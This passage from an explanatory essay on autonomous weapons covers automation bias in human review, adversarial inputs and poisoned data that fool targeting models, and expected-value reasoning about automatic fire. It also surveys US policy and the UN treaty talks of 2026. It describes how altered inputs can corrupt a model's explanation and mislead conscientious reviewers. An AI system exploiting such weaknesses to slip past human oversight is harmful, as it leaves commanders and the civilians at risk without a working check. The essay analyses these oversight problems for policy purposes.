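The article cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli operators in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, approved the Lavender system's targets without time to assess them. It also cites ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used American "digital escorts" to enter changes to government computer systems on behalf of engineers in China. Many of the escorts did not understand the code they were approving. These are second-hand accounts in an opinion piece, but they fit the history of Patriot and what researchers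 know about automation bias.

The dilemma is somewhat less severe than it looks, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The F-15E crew could recognise a church even though they could not have repeated the intelligence work that produced the coordinates. A useful check gives the reviewer information the machine did not use, such as a live picture or a call to the unit nearby. A software-generated explanation is a poorer check, because an opponent who can corrupt it can mislead a conscientious reviewer. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a truck so that the model still labelled it correctly but the explanation attributed the label to the cloudy sky.

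ARI agrees that supervision often turns into rubber-stamping, and concludes that the law should require real supervision. The Cipher Brief proposes slowing the system down or narrowing its task until review is possible, or else admitting that the machine decides and holding its developers and commanders responsible. Eckersley distrusted the compromise altogether and advised armed forces to avoid putting people in positions where an algorithm's recommendations shape their choices.

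The objection is sound against any policy that only requires people to be in the decision chain. A reviewer who approves everything adds delay without scrutiny, which is worse than having no reviewer if speed matters. But the objection does not justify removing reviewers who catch mistakes. An army can find out which kind of reviewer it has by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many are rejected.

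### Repairing every copy at once

A fix for one machine also works for every identical copy, and a software update reaches a thousand drones much faster than new training reaches a thousand operators. A whole fleet could therefore fail at the same time but never fail that way again, while human crews keep making a familiar mistake for years.

Amoroso and colleagues reply that no patches exist for altered inputs or poisoned data, because the weakness is inherent in deep learning. They are right about the general problem, since fixing a system against one trick does not protect it from the next. But the claim is too strong if it means that nothing can be repaired. In the RAND experiment with radar reflectors, retraining restored almost all of the detector's lost accuracy.

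A repair also comes after the discovery of the flaw. If *N* drones each meet the trick *k* times a day, the number of failures before the repair is roughly:

*Nk*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Here *t*₁ is the number of days until someone notices the problem and *t*₂ the number of days needed to develop and distribute an update. If 1,000 drones each meet a decoy once every ten days, taking two weeks to notice and three days to update them results in 1,700 failures. Sending the update a day sooner would prevent 100 of these, and noticing a week earlier would prevent 700. Operators who look at what the drones are attacking can notice the problem sooner, so human supervision and fast patching work well together.

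Fast updates are risky because a bad or hostile update reaches every copy just as quickly. Updates also come too late if a single failure is catastrophic, as it would be in a defense against nuclear missiles, the case that worried software experts in the 1980s.

### A ship's gun, a strike and a nuclear order

When nobody can decide in time, the choice is between firing automatically and holding fire. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss from holding fire if it is, and *H* the harm from firing if it is false. Automatic fire is then worthwhile only if:

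*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Suppose a missile would kill 100 people on a ship, and firing by mistake would kill the two crew members of a friendly jet. Automatic fire saves lives on average if the alarm has more than about a 2% chance of being real. An opponent can lower that chance by causing false alarms, but would need to cause about 50 for every real missile before automatic fire stopped saving lives on average.

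The Phalanx gun has other advantages. It fires at objects close to the ship, so few other things are in the way. Sailors aboard can see what it is doing and cut its power without relying on a radio or on software that an intruder might control. Being defensive is not enough by itself, because Patriot is also defensive but fires much farther out, among friendly aircraft.

Attacks on ground targets usually allow more time. A depot will still be there in five minutes, so *L* is small, while *H* may include hitting a building full of civilians. A moving launcher is a harder case, because it may fire or hide during the delay. Scharre sees little use for autonomous weapons that attack people, since soldiers on foot move slowly enough for a person to decide whether to attack. He also warns against sending armed autonomous drones on patrol during a crisis, because even a drone that correctly identifies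 an enemy radar could, by attacking it, start a war that nobody had chosen.

For a nuclear order, *H* could be millions of deaths and the destruction of both countries. Even a 99% chance that the alarm is real would not obviously justify launching automatically, especially for a country whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack. The case for waiting is stronger if an opponent or a third party could create a false alarm on purpose. A person could also decide wrongly, but a mistake would do so much harm that even a small chance of someone recognizing a false alarm, as Petrov did, justifies a good deal of delay.

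### The rules in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive permits these weapons but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised defences of bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from these approvals.

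The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, so the Pentagon has accepted the first steps of the argument. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a person to approve each attack. ARI still treated the 2023 version as current policy in April 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for an update, because nobody could agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. By then President Trump had ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

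ARI's five-second rule would be more specific. Commanders could waive it if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The rule would be easy to write into software, but five seconds is close to the shortest time in which people can understand anything, and an operator can spend it just waiting for the button to become active. ARI accepts that time alone is not enough, and would also require developers to report a system's known weaknesses before the Pentagon buys it.

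Reliability may also have played a part in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. ARI describes it as a disagreement over safety guardrails. Neither account makes clear whether Anthropic thought the technology too unreliable for such weapons or objected to them on principle. The difference matters because better technology could remove an objection about reliability but not one of principle.

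Countries discuss limits on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and limiting where and for how long others may operate. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an opponent can make a predictable weapon unpredictable by attacking its software or inputs. Inspectors would also struggle to verify human control, because it is not visible from outside and a country could change the software after an inspection. One proposed remedy is for each weapon to keep a secure record of who approved every attack.

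Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, 50 countries called for a mandate to negotiate binding rules. An Irish-led plan would have set aside 25 days for negotiations in 2027. The United States preferred to let each country set its own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian.

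The conference ended on 21 November without that mandate. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Because the treaty works by consensus, one country's refusal was enough to block the mandate. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which left open whether future measures would be binding (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, CNA, 2026). The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Humanitarian groups warned that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy (*Killer robots*, Foulkes, 2026).
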